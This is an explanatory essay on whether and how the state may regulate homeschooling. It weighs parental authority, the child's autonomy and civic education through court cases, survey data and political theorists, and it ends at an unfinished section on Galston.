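# Homeschooling regulation as the limiting case of educational pluralism

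## What is homeschooling, and why does it test the limits of educational pluralism?

Homeschooling, usually called home education in Britain, is education that parents direct themselves instead of enrolling a child at a school. Parents may do all the teaching, hire a tutor, share lessons with other families or buy an online course. *Homeschooling Fast Facts*, from the US campaign group Coalition for Responsible Home Education, uses the term "parent-directed education" for all these arrangements, which now include small shared "pods" and micro-schools.

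Statisticians need a more precise definition of homeschooling. *Parent and Family Involvement in Education* (Sempeles and Cui, 2024), which reports the main US federal survey, counts children aged 5 to 17 who are taught at home instead of at a school for all or most of the time. It excludes children enrolled at a school for more than 25 hours a week and those at home only because of a temporary illness. A child who attends a few school classes a week can therefore still count as homeschooled. For England, the Department for Education's *Elective home education* (2026) covers children whose parents choose to educate them at home instead of sending them to school full-time. It excludes children for whom a local authority arranges tuition outside school, for instance because they are too ill to attend.

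Homeschooling matters to political theory because it tests educational pluralism, the view that a state should allow, and perhaps fund, schooling based on different values. Most people in liberal democracies accept some version of this view. Homeschooling is its limiting, or most extreme, case because each family may choose its own teachers, curriculum and values with little outside restraint.

### Compulsory education and compulsory schooling

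A state can require every child to be educated without requiring any child to attend school. Under such a law, teaching a child at home is one way to comply. If the law requires school attendance, homeschooling is an offence unless the law makes an exception for it.

Education is compulsory in England, but children can receive it at home. The Department for Education's *Elective home education and children missing education* defines children "missing education" as those of compulsory school age who are neither registered at a school nor receiving suitable education in some other way, so the term does not cover a child whose parents teach her well at home. American states' laws on homeschooling vary a good deal, as McDaniel (2015) illustrates with two statutes in *Child's Play*. Alaska simply exempts homeschooling parents from its attendance law, while New York requires an education "at least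 substantially equivalent" to what similar children get in the state's schools.

According to *The Prima Facie Case against Homeschooling*, American states enacted compulsory schooling laws under the doctrine of parens patriae, which allows the state to act as guardian of those who cannot protect their own interests. On this account, the laws required parents to share custody of their children, for limited periods, with publicly certified teachers. If that is right, the school day was itself a safeguard, because it put every child in front of an adult from outside the family. A state that requires education but not school attendance loses this safeguard and must decide whether to replace it.

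*Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights* (Kunzman, 2012) draws a related distinction between schooling and education in the widest sense. Kunzman, who spent eight years interviewing and observing homeschooling families, imagines two twelve-year-olds who both practise the piano, compare prices at the grocery store and talk politics at dinner. None of this is school for the girl, who attends school from eight until three, but it is the curriculum for the homeschooled boy, whose mother records it as fine arts, mathematics and social studies. Liberal theorists generally let the state regulate schooling and leave upbringing to parents. That division works fairly well when the two can be told apart, but in a homeschooling family they often can't. Kunzman thinks this explains why many homeschooling parents see regulation as an intrusion into family life.

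### From the common school to the home

Educational pluralism ranges from the common school to homeschooling. The common school is publicly run and meant for children of all backgrounds and beliefs, and in its strictest form the law permits no alternative to it. When most people speak of pluralism, they mean the middle of the range, where parents choose among religious schools, secular private schools and charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), with or without public money for the fees. Other people run all of these schools, whereas in homeschooling the family provides the education itself.

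This last step is larger than it may look. A strict religious school may teach a single creed all day, but it employs teachers who are not the pupil's parents and who may notice that a child is hungry or cannot read. The classmates come from other households, even if they share the creed. The school also has a building that inspectors can visit and a roll with the child's name on it. A homeschooling family may well have some equivalent of each, but whether it must depends entirely on the law, and some places require none of them. In *On Regulating Homeschooling*, Reich (2008) counted ten US states in which parents did not have to register at all, so officials who wanted to check a child's progress would not have known where to find the child.

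In practice, homeschooling is usually less closed than the law permits. Just under half of the homeschooled children in Sempeles and Cui's survey took at least one online course, and about a fifth took all their courses online. In Education Next's *What State Policymakers Should Know About Homeschoolers*, Aaron Smith of the Reason Foundation, who opposes heavier regulation, reports that about 35 percent of homeschooling households also have a child in a public school. Among adults who were ever homeschooled, only 17 percent were homeschooled for their whole school career, and 56 percent were homeschooled for six years or fewer. These figures don't measure how many children have no regular teacher or classmate from outside the family, but they suggest that completely closed homes are much rarer than homeschooling itself, and that the philosophical argument is more about what the law permits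 than what the typical family does.

AI models now allow a similar last step. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until its values suit a single owner. No outside party has to check the result or even know that the model exists, which raises the question of how much of the reasoning about homeschooling also applies to these models.

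### Why Reich prefers homeschooling to the famous cases

In his 2002 book *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in American Education*, Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argued for treating homeschooling as a test case. Until then, theorists of parental authority had argued mostly about two lawsuits. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents wanted to withdraw their children from about two years of high school. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), religious parents objected to some of the reading in a public school classroom. According to Glanzer's *Rethinking the Boundaries and Burdens of Parental Authority over Education*, Reich thought these disputes had absorbed far too much of the field's energy.

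His reason was partly the scope of parents' control. The Yoder children had already spent eight years at school, and the Mozert parents objected to only part of the school day. A theorist can side with the parents in either case and still rely on the rest of the child's schooling to supply whatever the parents left out. Homeschooling may leave no such schooling to rely on, because parents can control the child's whole education from start to finish. Theorists therefore have to say where parental authority ends or accept the consequences of giving it no limit.

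Reich's other reason was scale. The estimated number of American homeschoolers rose from around 10,000 in the 1970s to between one and two million by the turn of the century. Even by a cautious estimate of 1.3 million, almost twice as many children were homeschooled as attended conservative Christian schools.

Glanzer defends homeschooling and disputes most of what Reich proposes to do about it, but he agrees that it makes a better case study than "the odd outliers" of the courtroom. One can agree with Reich that homeschooling is a good test of educational pluralism without accepting his answer, which weighs the separate interests of the parents, the state and the child.

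### The tools of regulation

Governments that want some control over homeschooling have six main tools, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Tool | What the law demands |
|---|---|
| Notification | Parents tell the authorities that they are educating the child at home. |
| Required subjects | Parents teach certain subjects, such as reading, mathematics or civics. |
| Assessment | The child takes a test, or an outsider reviews the child's work. |
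| Home visits | Parents let an official see the child or the place of teaching. |
| Approval | Parents obtain permission, which the authorities may refuse or withdraw. |
| Prohibition | Parents send the child to a school. |

The order in the table is only rough. A list of required subjects has little effect if nobody checks the child's work, and an annual test may burden a family more than one friendly visit, particularly if a bad result can end the homeschooling. Notification demands the least of parents, but it matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the authorities cannot test or visit a child they don't know about. Requiring approval is the sharpest change, because a family may not begin, or continue, until the authorities are satisfied. Under the weaker requirements, it may teach until they find something wrong.

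Actual proposals tend to combine several tools. Reich's 2002 list included registration, a requirement that parents show officials that their arrangements meet educational standards, a curriculum that engages the child with values other than the parents' own, and annual standardised tests. Children who repeatedly failed to make progress relative to their peers would have to attend school. He called the list "tentative and provisional" and left the details to democratic politics. A recent New Jersey bill, which Smith describes in his Education Next article, would in effect combine required subjects with fairly strict assessment. Parents would have to align their curriculum with the state's learning standards, keep a portfolio of the child's work and submit to an outside evaluation.

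### What the Supreme Court has and has not decided

American arguments about these tools lean on three decisions of the US Supreme Court, and a reader needs only the outline of each.

In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that banned teaching modern foreign languages to children who had not passed the eighth grade. The Court held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment includes the right to "establish a home and bring up children" and to control their education. It also accepted that a state may compel attendance at some school and make reasonable regulations for all schools.

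Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. The Court said that the child is "not the mere creature of the State" and that parents may choose a private school instead. Homeschooling advocates often quote that line. Reich quotes a different passage, in which the Court said that nobody was questioning the state's power to regulate and inspect all schools and to examine their teachers and pupils. The Court included the power to require attendance at some school, insist on teachers of good character, and demand studies "plainly essential to good citizenship". Reich says this is more than he has ever proposed for homeschoolers. He has a point, although the Court was writing about schools and describing a power that the parties had not disputed.

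*Wisconsin v. Yoder* went furthest in the parents' favour. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, but the Amish parents refused to send theirs beyond the eighth grade because they feared that high school would draw the children away from the community and its faith. The Court excused them on grounds of religious freedom. It relied heavily on the long history of the Amish and on the practical training their children received at home and on the farm, and doubted that many other groups could show the same. The justices again affirmed the state's power to impose "reasonable regulations for the control and duration of basic education".

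Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, and theorists have long discussed his opinion. Only one of the three children had testified that she objected to high school on religious grounds, and Douglas accepted the result in her case. He wanted the lower court to find out what the other two thought, since the decision would shape their future and a child who wished to go on to high school might lose the chance because of a parent's faith. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents and that the children's wishes were not at issue. Douglas thus raised the question of whether the child has a separate claim to a hearing, which the usual debate between parents and the state leaves out.

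The Supreme Court has apparently never ruled on homeschooling itself. Kunzman said so in 2012, adding that most legal scholars find no specific constitutional right to homeschool and that lower courts, with few exceptions, have not recognised one. He also thought it far from obvious how the Court would rule on such a case. In 2015, McDaniel still found no clarity about how far states may, or must, regulate homeschooling.

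The older opinions settle less than either side would like, partly because the justices did not have homeschooling in mind. In *Meyer* the Court remarked that education of the young was, practically speaking, possible only in schools run by specially qualified people. When the justices of the 1920s affirmed a power to regulate "all schools", they were picturing classrooms. Both sides now extend these precedents to homeschooling. Reich reads the power to regulate as covering parents who teach at home, because teaching is a different task from parenting even when one person does both. Many homeschooling parents regard their teaching as part of the home that *Meyer* protected.

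### How many children, and why

Sempeles and Cui report that about 1,765,000 children in the United States, or 3.4 percent of those aged 5 to 17, were homeschooled in the 2022–23 school year, the latest with a federal count. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the survey behind that count, last collected the data between January and August 2023, so any later national figure comes from another source.

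That estimate is uncertain. The overall response rate was 53.3 percent, and Kunzman notes that homeschooling parents are typically reluctant to answer government surveys, which would lower the figure. If homeschooled children appeared in the sample of 19,562 in proportion to their estimated share, there were fewer than 700 of them. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which used a broader definition, put the share at nearly 6 percent for the same year. Researchers who have compared the two surveys suggest treating their estimates as the ends of a range.

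The gap between the surveys also makes claims about growth harder to assess. EdChoice's *How Homeschooling Became the Fastest Growing Education Model*, from a group that campaigns for school choice, reports that homeschooling has roughly doubled since before the pandemic, from around 3 percent to about 6. The lower number matches the federal education survey and the higher one matches the Census survey, so much of the doubling may reflect a change of definition. In the federal education survey, the share was 3.4 percent in 2011–12, 2.8 percent in 2018–19 and 3.4 percent again in 2022–23. Pew Research Center's *A look at homeschooling in the U.S* calls the two most recent figures "roughly on par".

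Homeschooling appears to have grown since then, though national growth is hard to measure. Angela Watson of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Tuccille (2025), found an average increase of 5.4 percent in 2024–25, compared with about 2 percent a year before the pandemic. More than a third of the states with data had their highest numbers ever. But her figures come from state records, and only 30 states track their numbers, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited in Fox News' *Idaho homeschooling 'continues to grow'*. The states without counts are probably those that require the least of parents.

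England's figures come from local authorities instead of a household survey. The Department for Education reports 126,000 home-educated children on the census day in autumn 2025. That was nearly 13 percent more than a year earlier and about 1.5 percent of the age group, according to The Week's *The rise of homeschooling*. More than 175,000 children were home-educated at some point in the 2024–25 school year, a higher figure because children move in and out. The next national figures are due this winter. Lucas (2026), in *Ballooning numbers of home-educated children have EHCPs*, found an 8 percent rise across 82 councils since October 2025, which would put the national total near 136,000 if those councils are typical.

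Local authorities have had to submit these returns only since autumn 2024, and the department still labels the statistics "in development". A larger weakness is that councils can report only the children they know about. Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer to Parliament in March 2026 that parents had no legal duty to inform the authorities. A new Act will change this by introducing registration, and the Department for Education's *Children Not in School statutory guidance* (2026) is open for consultation until February 2027. If registration identifies children whom councils did not know about, the count will rise even if no more families leave school.

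As for motives, American parents could tick as many reasons as they liked in the federal survey and then name the most important one.

| Reason | Important (%) | Most important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about the environment of other schools | 83 | 28 |
| Moral instruction | 75 | 6 |
| Emphasis on family life together | 72 | 8 |
| Dissatisfaction with academic instruction at other schools | 72 | 17 |
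| Religious instruction | 53 | 11 |
| A nontraditional approach to education | 50 | 8 |

Moral and religious instruction matter to most homeschooling parents, but only about one in six name either as their main reason for homeschooling. For 45 percent, the main reason is poor teaching or the school environment, which includes such things as safety, drugs and negative peer pressure.

The theorists' picture of a family with a rival creed fits England even less well. Mental health was the most frequently cited reason for home educating in autumn 2025, at 16 percent of cases, ahead of "philosophical or preferential" reasons at 12 percent, according to EdExec's *Understanding the Rise in Home Schooling*. Lucas also found that the number of home-educated children with an education, health and care plan, which formally sets out support for a child with special needs, had risen by 23 percent in a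 year, almost three times as fast as home education overall. Many of these families may have had no objection to the values of the common school and left because it could not cope with their child.

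## Does a child's interest in autonomy justify state oversight?

Reich bases his case for oversight on what a child needs to run her own life as an adult. The case does not depend on why a family chose to homeschool, and Reich says that he does not suspect the parents' motives. Where the law demands nothing of homeschoolers, perhaps only a child's parents can tell whether she is getting what she needs.

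### The interests of parents, the state and the child

In Glanzer's account of the 2002 book, Reich traces parents' claims over education to two sources. Parents have their own stake, since raising a child is part of how they live out their idea of a good life. The child also needs somebody to look after her welfare, and her parents are usually best placed to do it. Reich accepts both, but thinks the child's welfare justifies less parental authority than parents suppose. People disagree about a child's "best interests" because they disagree about what makes a life good. Parents can avoid this disagreement by appealing only to undisputed needs, such as food, shelter and affection, but meeting those needs doesn't entitle anyone to choose a curriculum. So parents must either drop the standard of best interests or let the state and the child help define it.

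The state has two interests. It needs citizens with a civic education, whose content Reich leaves open, and adults who can function independently. Independent functioning includes what he calls baseline competencies, such as reading a street sign or filling out a job application. It also includes minimalist autonomy, which is much harder to define. In an earlier paper, quoted in King's *The Liberal State Thesis* (2005), Reich described the state as having a "backstop role" behind the parents.

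The child needs the same competencies and autonomy, but for her own sake. Without autonomy she could not genuinely consent to the society she lives in, and she would risk growing up servile and lacking self-respect. Reich treats this as a separate interest because the child cannot count on anyone else to protect it, since some parents and some states do not want her to become autonomous.

Reich argued that no one party, whether parents, the state or the child, may have sole authority over education, because that would lead to "parental despotism, state authoritarianism, or child despotism". In his 2008 reply to Glanzer, he added that even a democratic majority may not give parents sole authority. He also said that courts should consider the child's views where appropriate, much as Justice Douglas had wanted in *Yoder*.

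King, a political scientist who homeschools his own two children, denies that a child has an educational interest separate from her parents'. He believes that children are God's creation and parents are their stewards, who answer to God for how their children are educated. In his view, the state comes last, after relatives and church members, and should step in only where parents have failed badly. Reich thinks many defenders of homeschooling reason in roughly this way, which leaves the two sides little common ground. Glanzer is a more useful opponent because he accepts that parents, the state and the child each have an interest, and agrees that each interest has limits.

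### Minimalist autonomy and the end of parental authority

Minimalist autonomy requires that a person can reflect independently and critically on her basic commitments, values, desires and beliefs, whether or not she chose them, and that she has a range of meaningful ways of living open to her. A woman who has thought hard about leaving her community but could not survive outside it lacks minimalist autonomy, as does one who could leave but has never been able to imagine doing so.

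Reich calls this autonomy "minimalist" because he does not expect people to invent themselves. A devout Catholic or someone who never leaves her village can be autonomous, as long as nobody compelled her to live that way and she could reconsider if the life stopped seeming worthwhile. A person who follows her parents' urging without hesitation or thought is not autonomous.

Reich's standard for autonomy becomes more demanding when he describes how children reach it. He argues that a child needs "sustained intellectual engagement with diverse values and beliefs", not just the knowledge that other people believe other things, and that she should be able to examine her own and other people's political beliefs both critically and sympathetically. Glanzer doubts that even the adults who write for political magazines can all do this.

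In Reich's view, parental authority ends where parents use it in ways that compromise the child's growth into an independent adult, or that disable or retard her minimalist autonomy. The word "retard" makes this limit much stricter than one based on abuse or neglect, since ordinary parents often slow their children's independence.

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A child has an interest of her own in becoming autonomous, and a liberal state shares it.
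2. Parents hold authority over education partly for the child's sake, so they may not use it to defeat that interest.
3. Children become autonomous by engaging seriously with values other than their parents'.
4. Homeschooling parents can withhold that engagement completely, and where they need not register, no official may find out.
5. The state should therefore regulate homeschooling so that the engagement takes place.

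Glanzer accepts much of the moral part of Reich's argument. But the argument depends on the claim that engagement with other values is what makes children autonomous. This is a claim about child development, and Glanzer complains that Reich offers no evidence for it.

Only one of Reich's four proposals, the curriculum requirement, directly serves a child's autonomy. Registration addresses the worry that problems would go unnoticed, and annual tests check academic progress. Requiring parents to prove that their arrangements are adequate settles who bears the burden of proof, which is a separate dispute. To meet the curriculum requirement, parents could submit their curriculum to local school officials for review, choose materials from a state-approved list, or enrol the child in some public school or community college classes that centre on cultural diversity. Some families could therefore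 comply without the child ever entering a school, although Reich also hoped to draw homeschoolers back to the public system and called this "a necessary complement" to regulation.

Reich later explained that he had called the list provisional because political philosophy can settle only a few policies. It can show that a liberal democracy must have some, such as equal rights for all citizens, and must not have others, such as a law that lets rich candidates buy votes. Philosophers can also propose standards for public debate, but the rest is for voters and legislators to decide. On homeschooling, Reich's principles rule out sole parental authority but do not settle whether a state should keep a list of approved textbooks. This makes his position easier to defend but less definite. A legislature that required little more than registration might claim to have honoured the child's interest,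 and that claim would be difficult to refute from his principles alone.

### Open futures, servility and enrolment

Before Reich, the philosopher Joel Feinberg had also limited parents' authority for the sake of the adult their child will become. He coined the phrase "the child's right to an open future" in 1980. In his account, which Millum examines in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, some adult rights can be violated before a child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" because adults must save them for the child until she can exercise them.

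Millum finds Feinberg ambiguous about how open a child's future must be. Sometimes Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, and sometimes he asked only that "certain key options" stay open. The stronger demand is implausible because any upbringing closes off some lives. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin is not training as a gymnast, and a child who grows up outside a close religious community can never have had a childhood inside one. The more moderate demand is easier to accept, but someone must then decide which options are key, and Feinberg's derivation gives no way of choosing.

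Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that the derivation fails anyway. Cutting off a baby's legs violates a right to bodily integrity that the baby has now, so our horror at it is weak evidence for a right to future options. The baby also loses the capacity to walk, which is different from losing access to particular walks. Appealing to the autonomy the child will have later doesn't help either, because respecting people's choices means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. Millum concludes that whatever is sound in claims about an open future rests on the child's interests or on rights that nobody disputes.

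Reich can accept this conclusion because he argues from interests. But his definition of autonomy also includes "a range of meaningful life options", and he has no better rule than Feinberg's for how wide the range must be.

Eamonn Callan's *Creating Citizens* (1997) offers a standard that does not require counting a child's options. Callan regards raising a child as one of the central projects of a parent's own life, and he thinks a state becomes repressive if it denies parents substantial latitude to pass on their faith. But in his view parents may not make the child servile, so ignorant of other ways of living and so hostile to them that she can only defer to the ideal her parents chose for her. An official who followed Callan would worry less about how many religions a child had studied than about whether she had learned to despise other religions without knowing what they teach.

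Matthew Clayton goes much further in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). He begins with political liberalism, the view that those who hold state power must justify it by reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies can share. People do not choose their first state, cannot easily escape its power, and are deeply affected by it. Clayton observes that the same is true of children and their parents, and concludes that parents may not enrol a child in a religion, or in any other contested view of the good life, before she can decide for herself. They may practise their own religion and tell her about it, but they may not baptise her to make her a member of their church.

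This radical view adds less to the case for overseeing homeschoolers than one might expect. It applies just as much to parents who send their children to the common school and pray with them at bedtime. It also concerns what parents may rightly do, and showing that officials should stop parents who violate it would take a further argument. Political liberals can also reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Moral Education in the Liberal State* defends latitude for reasonable citizens to choose the worldview in which their own children learn. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether a parent is more like a government, which must not take sides about the good life, or more like a citizen, who may.

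### The case for trusting parents

Some of the best defences of parents are liberal. In *Religious Parents, Secular Schools*, Burtt (1994) argues that liberal democratic ideals fare best when parents who object to the public school curriculum may structure their children's education to fit their beliefs. She accuses the critics of distorting what religious parents want. A mother who wants lessons that support her daughter's faith need not want to stop her daughter from thinking.

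Glanzer suggests that such an upbringing might even lead to autonomy, because a child may need to be at home in one tradition before she can judge others, just as a musician must practice for years before she is free to play Mozart. He points to the novels of Chaim Potok, whose young characters meet a broad range of views, from atheist scholars to Hasidic Jews, and do most of their critical thinking within Judaism. Robinson (2017), in *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values*, also rests the parents' claim on children's own interests. Glanzer's account of how many people learn to think seems plausible. But it still requires children to learn to criticize after they are initiated into a tradition, and a state that accepted the account could reasonably ask when they will do so.

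The law professor Stephen Gilles is more concerned with who should decide. His *Hey, Christians, Leave Your Kids Alone!* reviews a 1998 book by James Dwyer, who wanted to abolish parental rights and have judges settle disputes between parents and the state without presuming that the parents are right. Canopy Forum's *Law, Religion, and Education* (2024) reports that scholars with child-centred views have frequently called for curtailing or even abandoning parental rights. Gilles defends what he calls "liberal parentalism", under which the state defers to parents unless their view of the child's interests is plainly unreasonable, so parents prevail when both sides' views are reasonable.

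Gilles compares the mistakes parents make with those officials make. A presumption in parents' favour means that officials will correct fewer parental mistakes, but it also prevents some mistakes by officials. Parents see the child every day, generally care more about her than any official does, and live with the results for decades. A judge sees many children and, Gilles suspects, will tend to believe the state agency, which appears in court again and again. Abolishing parental rights would not free children from adult control, because the state would gain more of it. Gilles has also argued that educating a child consists of communicating ideas to her, so the state often restricts parents' speech when it interferes. *Education Is Speech* has since revived that argument.

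The comparison is persuasive on whether a shy eight-year-old is ready for long division, because love and close knowledge of the child help answer that question. They help less with autonomy, because parents can know their daughter perfectly, want the best for her, and still not want her to be able to leave their faith. Gilles could reply that valuing autonomy so highly is only one reasonable view of a child's good, and that officials should not impose it. That reply works if autonomy is one good among many, but Reich, unlike Gilles, treats it as a limit on anyone's authority over a child.

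Parents may also have a duty to pass on their values. Howell (2005), in *Parental Duty and the Shape of the Future*, notes that liberal states often restrict private interests for the public good but try hard not to make people act against their consciences. Most parents think it would be wrong not to raise their children by their own moral commitments. If they are right, critics must explain why some parents are wrong to do what most people consider a duty. Howell complains that critics tend to avoid this question by talking about Nazis and cultists. His argument is strongest against Clayton, who objects to enrolling a child in her parents' faith even when they believe they owe it to her. It is weaker against Reich, because a duty to teach one's own values does not require parents to conceal other people's.

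Howell later helped develop a defence that does not depend on religion. Merry and Howell (2009), in *Can intimacy justify home education?*, define an intimate relationship by five conditions: affection, mutual knowledge, shared experience, open communication and trust. They hold that no amount of money or educational opportunity makes up for losing intimacy.

Homeschooling families spend more time together, but Merry and Howell do not think that this settles much, because a small gain in one good has to be weighed against other goods. They identify three cases in which school might destroy intimacy between parents and children and homeschooling would preserve it: failure, bullying and exposure to risky behaviour such as drug use. A child who does badly at school may be ashamed, pretend not to care, avoid anything difficult and so fail again. Her parents then no longer know what is wrong and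 cannot help. A teacher with 20 or 30 pupils can easily miss the signs, whereas attentive parents who teach her themselves will probably notice. Bullying can also distance children from their parents, because children often hide it from adults. Merry and Howell cite American figures for 2007, when between 4.7 and 6.5 percent of high school students, depending on their grade, felt too unsafe to go to school.

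They limit the defence to "attentive" parents, who adapt to the child, show warmth, explain what they expect, mean what they say and help her to think through consequences. These parents have a prima facie justification, which autonomy or some other value might still outweigh. The defence also depends on the school. At Clearwater School, their example, parents are closely involved, bullying is rare and teachers meet each child's needs, so a family there has nothing to insure against. Where a child is very vulnerable, they think that parents may even have a duty to teach her at home.

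The argument from intimacy fits the English families who left school over mental health much better than most of the literature. But it gives parents a reason to teach at home without giving them a reason to keep other beliefs from their children. Merry and Howell say that parents can have intimacy without restricting critical thinking, and they reject any defence that rests on parents' wishes alone. A parent could accept both this argument and Reich's curriculum requirement.

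### One devout family

Suppose two devout parents teach their daughter at home. She is twelve, secure and much loved, and she reads well above her age. Her books, friends and teachers all come from one faith, and she learns about other beliefs only as errors. The usual grounds for intervention, such as neglect or poor schoolwork, are absent, so any case for changing her education has to rest on autonomy. Glanzer confronts Reich with a similar case, an Orthodox Jewish girl whose parents encourage her to examine other views from the standpoint of Orthodox Judaism. The answers below are inferences from each theorist's principles.

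| Theorist | What the state may do |
|---|---|
| Reich | Register and test her, and require materials or classes that engage her with other values. |
| Feinberg | Make sure that outside influences reach her, while her parents go on teaching their faith. |
| Callan | Intervene if she is growing up servile, and otherwise leave her parents wide latitude. |
| Clayton | Regard her parents as wronging her, though whether to enforce this is a further question. |
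| Burtt | Let her parents build her education around their faith. |
| Gilles | Nothing, unless her parents' choices are plainly unreasonable. |
| Merry and Howell | Respect the choice of home if school would endanger the family's intimacy, and weigh her autonomy separately. |
| Glanzer | Nothing, unless it has evidence that she lacks basic skills. |

Feinberg expected parents to make every reasonable effort to pass on their values by teaching and example, provided that they let their children meet outside influences at school. Most parents meet this condition simply by sending their children to school. A homeschooled child has no school, so the same fairly lenient principle requires the state to act, which may make Feinberg's answer look surprisingly strict.

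Knowing that a homeschooled girl's parents are loving does not settle whether she is becoming autonomous. Researchers have found that the traits Merry and Howell list under attentive parenting help children take on their parents' values, so a warm home is likely to pass on a worldview more effectively than a harsh one. Attentive parents also teach children to give reasons and make decisions, so the girl may be learning both to think for herself and to agree with her parents.

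Would anything be wrong if a woman of twenty-five lived gladly by her parents' faith and could explain why? Ebels-Duggan observes in *Featured Philosop-her* that even the Amish want their children to grow up to live by values they accept as their own. If autonomy meant only that, a successful Amish upbringing would produce it. Reich has to say that autonomy also requires real alternatives, which the woman must at some point have been able to take seriously. It is unclear whether an observer could ever tell that she had been able to.

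### Does exposure to other views make a child autonomous?

Glanzer calls Reich's minimalist autonomy a noble educational goal but doubts that an official could apply it. The official would have to decide how much contact with other traditions a nine-year-old needs, and whether she must reflect critically only on her religion and politics or also on her friends and choice of clubs. Reich calls measuring autonomy, especially in children, a "probably quixotic quest". Because he cannot test whether children have become autonomous, he prescribes what they should be taught. Glanzer compares this to making every child study the Ten Commandments when nobody can agree on what "moral" means.

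Teaching children about other ways of life may not make them more autonomous, either. A student can sit through a course on world religions without taking any of them seriously, and Glanzer thinks such brief study, with no thought of commitment, trivialises beliefs that people live by. He also finds no proof in Reich's book that public schools make children more autonomous than homeschooling parents do. In public schools, pupils may become servile to their peers, and textbooks may offer a narrow range of ways to live. He then replaces "parental" with "state" in Reich's limit on parental authority, so that the state's authority over education would also end wherever it held back a child's autonomy.

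Reich concedes that his curriculum might not reliably foster autonomy, but he replies that no policy guarantees its result and says he would welcome better ideas. He also admits that he never compared public schools with homeschools, because his reasons were mainly theoretical. He adds that anyone who still doubts the argument from autonomy can set it aside, since the need for basic skills is enough to justify registration and tests.

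The reply about guarantees is fair, but it does not answer a more modest complaint. Reich needs some reason to think that required engagement makes autonomy more likely, and if nobody can measure autonomy in children, it is hard to see where good evidence would come from. The comparison with public schools matters less than Glanzer supposes. It counts against Reich's hope of drawing families back to those schools, but his curriculum requirement would leave the twelve-year-old at home. For her, the question is whether some serious contact with other views would help her judge her parents' faith. It would be odd if it did not help at least slightly, since nobody can weigh a way of life they have met only as an error.

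If the state required only basic skills, this girl would appear on the register, pass the test every year and go on learning exactly what she learns now. If autonomy justifies any change to her education, it probably justifies the outside class more easily than the official review of her parents' curriculum. In a class she would meet people who hold other beliefs, and her parents could go on teaching theirs. A reviewer would have to decide whether a family's books engage with other values seriously enough, with no agreed measure for deciding. Gilles has good reason not to trust officials with that kind of judgement.

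## May the state require civic education or exposure to values that parents reject?

The outside class suggested for the twelve-year-old would serve her own interest in being able to judge her parents' faith. The civic argument for regulating her education rests on other people's interests, so it does not depend on whether she would be better off. In six years she will be able to vote and help decide how the law treats neighbours whose beliefs she has so far heard described only as errors.

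"Civic education" covers at least three requirements that writers on both sides often conflate. The state may want a homeschooled child to know facts about government, such as how a bill becomes law. It may want her to have civic virtues, above all tolerance, so that she respects the rights of people she believes to be damned. Or it may want her to engage sympathetically with other ways of life, which means asking what it would be like to live as a Muslim or an atheist and whether she might have reason to. Reich's curriculum requirement is of this third kind.

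A devout mother can teach the separation of powers without saying anything she thinks false, and an official can check whether her daughter has learned it by asking a few questions. Most religious parents can teach tolerance too, often for religious reasons, but a child may give all the right answers about tolerance without being tolerant. Sympathetic engagement is harder both to teach in good conscience and to check, because the mother may believe it is wrong to present another religion as something her daughter might choose, and nobody has a good test for sympathy.

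Facts about government are therefore the easiest of these to require at home, and even some opponents of regulation give reasons to require them. Glanzer points out that the United States expects immigrants applying for citizenship to use English, know some American history and government, have good moral character and be attached to the principles of the Constitution, but does not test them for autonomy. He means this as an objection to Reich, but if the state may ask an adult newcomer how Congress works, it is hard to see why it may not ask a homeschooled sixteen-year-old. The comparison is imperfect because a citizen by birth keeps her vote even if she knows nothing about Congress.

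### Gutmann and Macedo on forming citizens

The political theorist Amy Gutmann gave the civic argument its best-known form in *Democratic Education* (1987). She argued that a democracy has to reproduce itself by educating the children who will one day govern it. If either parents or the government had complete authority over education, they could raise children who were unable to think about any way of life except the one they were taught. Her principle of "nonrepression" therefore forbids the state, and any group within it, from using education to stifle rational deliberation about rival ideas of the good life and the good society.

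Gutmann had schools mainly in mind, but the principle of nonrepression arguably matters more at home. Pupils whose school board censors the library still go home to parents who may disagree with the board, while a homeschooled child may have no second source of ideas. Even so, nonrepression is mostly a prohibition, so parents who teach their faith as the truth but let their daughter read its critics do not seem to violate it.

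In "Civic Education and Social Diversity" (1995), Gutmann argued that citizens must respect people who live differently, not just leave them alone. She also thought that good citizenship takes largely the same skills as deliberating about one's own life. Many religious parents fear this overlap, because a girl who has learned to weigh a stranger's political argument fairly may start to weigh her father's religious arguments in the same way. A state that requires only civic skills may therefore promote autonomy as well.

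Stephen Macedo, another political theorist, is more concerned with institutions. In *Diversity and Distrust* (2000) he argued that liberal democracy depends on citizens having habits such as tolerating opponents and giving reasons that others can share. People are not born with these habits, and some communities do not teach them. Macedo thinks the state may deliberately encourage these habits, and he accepts that this will be harder on some religions than others.

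Much of what Macedo values in a common school comes from attending it. Pupils sit next to children whose parents they would otherwise never meet, lose arguments to them and still have to share a table at lunch. A list of required subjects can't reproduce that at home, so his reasoning supports regular contact with other children more than it supports a civics textbook. It also assumes that attending school together makes a society more cohesive, which Merry and Karsten (2010), in *Restricted Liberty, Parental Choice and Homeschooling*, say nobody has convincingly shown.

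A democracy can survive some intolerant voters, and homeschooled children are a small minority, most of whom are not cut off from other people. So if the state's only concern is that institutions need enough good citizens, it has little reason to interfere with one family. Gutmann avoids this difficulty because she thinks each child is entitled to an education that lets them take part in governing.

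### Galston's defence of diversity

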